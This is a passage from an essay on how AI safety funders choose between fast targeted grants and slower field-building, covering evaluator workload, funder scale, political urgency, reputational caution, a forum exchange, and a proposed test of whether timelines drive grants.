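Private funders also face legal limits. SFF can't fund independent researchers unless a charity agrees to receive the money for them. A six-month grant to one experienced person may be among the fastest ways to get useful work done, but finding a sponsor takes time, and some people won't find one. SFF can support charities in most countries, but the rules for companies are stricter outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. SFF may therefore fund a slow project at a German university over a faster one at a German start-up,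 regardless of Tallinn's views on AI.

### Too many applications, and too much money

In 2026, SFF's evaluators each had more than 200 applications to review after a first round of filtering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that SFF expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on the round. That allows about nine minutes per application if the evaluator holds no meetings. He spent longer than that, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time.

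Someone with nine minutes can judge an organisation he knows much more easily than one he doesn't. This favours established recipients, whether they run training programmes or build inspection tools. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave Marius Hobbhahn his first safety grant, has also relied on people with other jobs. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) invited questions from the public, one of its managers was a senior researcher at Rethink Priorities and another, Oliver Habryka, ran Lightcone Infrastructure.

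Habryka has since founded Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors can share evaluators. Its evaluators don't have to consider every application, so they can specialise. A donor who joined might start funding small, fast projects because an evaluator had time to review them, even if her timelines hadn't changed.

A funder's budget also matters because giving away a large sum in small grants takes many grantmakers. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announces a database for donors and applicants, and argues that the big funders suit large grants, repeat recipients and people already in their networks. Its example of a project they might miss is one that needs $30,000 to get through the next quarter. A funder giving away $1 billion a year in grants of that size would have to make more than 33,000 grants. Even if all 60 of the world's full-time AI safety grantmakers worked for it, each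 would have to approve over 500.

A billion-dollar funder has to support institutions, which may take two years to hire staff. A donor with $100,000 usually can't, and instead funds individual researchers, who can start work within days. The average delay between a grant and the work it funds would therefore be very different for the two funders even if they agreed about everything to do with AI.

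### Disagreement about what works

Some grantmakers reject field-building because they think it makes the situation worse. In *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, a grantmaker who advises a donor on Lightcone Commons argues that unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe if alignment theory were anywhere near its current level. The grantmaker wants to delay unaligned superintelligence or make it more likely that an aligned one comes first, and requires technical work to be ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems.

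The same grantmaker turns down field-building that has no clear direction or defers to consensus, especially programmes that mostly supply staff to the AI labs or don't teach trainees how serious the situation is. More time wouldn't answer this objection, because a programme that sends most of its graduates to work on AI capabilities will have sent more of them by 2045 than by 2030. The grantmaker might change their mind after seeing where a programme's graduates went and what they worked on.

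Funders may also agree about when AI will automate research but disagree about how quickly it will improve afterwards. In the worked example, Funder S preferred the targeted grant, with crowding of 1.2 a year and a three-year lag for field-building. That calculation assumed that only work finished before AI arrived was useful. If people could still influence the outcome for just under a year and a half after that, the field-building grant would overtake the targeted one. If they could do so for five years, it would be worth nearly two and a half times as much to S.

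Two funders with the same timelines as S could therefore make opposite choices if one expected AI to go from automating research to superintelligence in a few months and the other expected it to take several years. This assumes that people's work would still be useful once AI could do research. If it wouldn't be, the extra years would be a reason to save money for computing power rather than train people.

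### Deadlines that have nothing to do with AI

A funder can be in a hurry for political reasons. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, justifies a grant for polling and communications in Britain by arguing that the country's AI safety institutions are politically vulnerable for a short time, and that defending them now costs far less than rebuilding them later. This argument would work just as well for someone who didn't expect advanced AI until 2045, so the grant need not be a bet on short timelines.

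Founders Pledge also granted $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that coordinates about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. The grant supports the field as a whole, so that organisations can respond together when something happens.

The essay *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) goes further and uses political urgency to argue for field-building. It claims that a dollar spent in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't, partly because the Trump administration was still forming its position on AI and candidates were running for office. It also says that good programmes can recruit talented young people while they are choosing careers. This is a weaker reason to hurry than an election, because students choose careers every year, though a student who becomes a banker in 2026 may be hard to recruit in 2028. The essay's conclusion about what urgency means for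 training is nearly the opposite of the usual one.

### Fear of embarrassment

The same essay argues that too few donors will take risky bets and put their names behind public campaigns. A donor who worries about her reputation has good reason to prefer funding a university. Few people would criticise her for paying for a doctorate, even if the student achieved nothing, but a failed political campaign could embarrass her for years.

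Mowshowitz expects most new donors from AI companies to start with safe choices that are easy to explain, or to give their money to cautious organisations that make correlated mistakes. If these donors all fund universities, their portfolios will look as though they have long timelines. But the grantmaker who turns down undirected field-building doesn't much mind if a project looks weird to people who know little about the subject.

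One way to test whether a donor declines to fund a campaign because of her reputation or her AI timelines is to offer her anonymity. If she would fund the campaign secretly but not publicly, her timelines don't explain her refusal.

### Scott Alexander's question

Scott Alexander, who has served as an SFF evaluator, questioned Muehlhauser's claim that grantmakers were scarce in a comment posted under his own name on 17 May 2026. Muehlhauser replied the next day under his usual username, lukeprog.

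Alexander couldn't see how three things could all be true: SFF does good, Coefficient Giving is desperate for grantmakers, and organisations he thinks well of lack funding. If SFF's quick investigations work, Coefficient Giving could use them too, but if they don't, SFF is doing harm, and he wanted to know so that he could stop helping.

Alexander named Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and the Tarbell Center, which supports AI journalism, only as quick examples. The extra money he had in mind for the five would total $50 million, more than SFF expected to give to all causes in 2026, so SFF wouldn't have the money to do what he suggested even if its evaluators agreed with him about everything. SFF's recommendations for 2025 included about $2.75 million for four of the five.

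In his reply, Muehlhauser cited the wish for more varied funders, Coefficient Giving's funding bar and its shortage of staff time, but did not mention timelines. He also suspected, based on private information about the organisations, that some of SFF's other choices were mistakes. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year.

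The exchange is evidence that factors other than timelines matter, but it is weaker evidence that timelines don't. Alexander didn't ask about fast and slow grants, and his list includes both a training programme and an organisation that tests AI models. The bar could also depend on timelines: if a grantmaker multiplies a project's benefits by the chance that they arrive in time, a project may sometimes fall below the bar because it is too slow, even though nobody has mentioned a date. In his original post, Muehlhauser also gave shorter timelines as a reason for creating more new organisations.

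Another participant suggested that Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight, and that this was a reason to make AI grants carefully. If staff agree, they may investigate grants for longer, which would hurt targeted grants most.

Larks, a regular on the forum, suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to each organisation. SFF's evaluators could then stop spending time on applicants who were about to receive a large grant anyway. If Coefficient Giving added "too slow" to the list, sharing the reasons would also help outsiders see how often timelines were involved.

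### Beliefs that follow the money

Even if funders with short timelines did make faster grants, the grants might have come before the beliefs. An organisation that has just hired staff for a ten-year fellowship programme has a reason to be persuaded by forecasts that advanced AI is far off. Someone who no longer believed in short timelines would find it awkward to run a team with "short timelines" in its name. Applicants can also work out what a funder expects and describe their work accordingly.

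People sometimes choose a job first and find the best argument for it later. Julian Hazell admits that he became a grantmaker because it was the only AI safety job available to him, he liked the people, and he was running out of savings, not because he thought it was the most useful thing he could do. He soon concluded that grantmaking had enormous leverage, which may well be true, but he formed that belief too late for it to explain why he took the job.

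Financial ties make it harder to find independent opinions. 80,000 Hours warns that a shortage of grantmakers may delay the new money for years. It also discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that its guide's author used to work there. The warning may still be correct, but treating it and Coefficient Giving's own statements as separate evidence would mean counting some of the same opinions twice.

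Funders also pay for forecasts. In 2025 SFF recommended just over $2 million for the AI Futures Project, whose forecast dates are now among the earliest. A commenter on Tallinn's philanthropy overview thanked him for helping to start the project. SFF also recommended $750,000 for Metaculus, where the median forecast is several years later. Tallinn's grants affect which timelines other funders read, though he doesn't seem to have chosen forecasters who agree with one another.

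The order of events would help show whether a funder's timelines shaped her grants or the reverse. If she published her timelines in January, changed them in June after reading a new forecast and changed her grants in September, the belief probably came first. If she announced short timelines only after hiring a team for urgent projects, it would be much harder to tell. Outsiders rarely get such a record because the big AI safety funders don't publish scoring rubrics, let alone the probabilities behind them.

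### How two funders could find out

Two funders who disagree could test whether the date is the reason by asking each other what would change their minds. They would need a list of perhaps ten real applications that both could afford and were legally able to fund. Then:

1. They agree on what counts as arrival, such as the point after which people can no longer prevent a takeover. Each writes down a distribution for it.
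2. Separately, each decides which of the ten applications to fund.
3. Each moves their median five years towards the other's and decides again, keeping every other belief the same.
4. They show each other both sets of decisions and discuss only the grants on which they first disagreed.

They also have to say how the rest of the distribution moves. The table applies the test to Funders S and L, with crowding of 1.2 a year and a three-year lag for field-building. S's median is six years away and L's is twelve. "Stretched" and "compressed" mean multiplying every waiting time by the same number.

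| Timelines | Targeted | Field-building |
|---|---|---|
| S, as before | **1.69** | 1.18 |
| S, every date five years later | 0.68 | **1.67** |
| S, stretched to a median of eleven years | 0.99 | **1.03** |
| L, as before | 0.67 | **1.29** |
| L, compressed to a median of seven years | 1.30 | **1.62** |

If S moves every date five years later, she clearly prefers field-building, because AI can no longer arrive before the grant produces anything. If she instead stretches the distribution to reach the same median, she is almost indifferent, because she still sees a 30% chance that AI arrives in under four years, when the field-building grant would barely have started to produce results.

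A five-year change in the date would change S's choice but not L's, because L chooses field-building either way. S might persuade L more easily by discussing how fast the field will grow, since L would switch to the targeted grant if crowding were fast enough.

Funders can be wrong about what they would do if their timelines changed, as Conrad's complaint about his colleagues suggests. A funder may sincerely say that she would cancel a fellowship programme if her median timeline moved to 2029, then keep it when that happens because she likes the students. Both funders should therefore save their answers and compare them with what they do the next time their timelines move by several years. Eli Lifland's recent revisions suggest that this may happen soon.

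Lightcone Commons could run the test on a larger scale, because its evaluators already draw a curve showing how much they value additional money for each organisation. They could draw a second curve that assumes a median AI timeline five years later. If the curves for doctorates moved and those for three-month courses hardly did, donors would know which grants depended on the timeline. Lightcone Commons' second round should finish in January 2027. The answers could also be published on the EA Forum, whose *Funding Strategy Week (2025)* invited donors and organisations to share how they decide where to give.

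The funders will probably find some grants that they would decide the same way even if their timelines changed. For these, each could say what would change their decision, such as a second grantmaker, a charity willing to sponsor the applicant or proof that a programme's graduates stay in safety work. If one funder can't think of anything, the other at least learns that they needn't spend another meeting on timelines.
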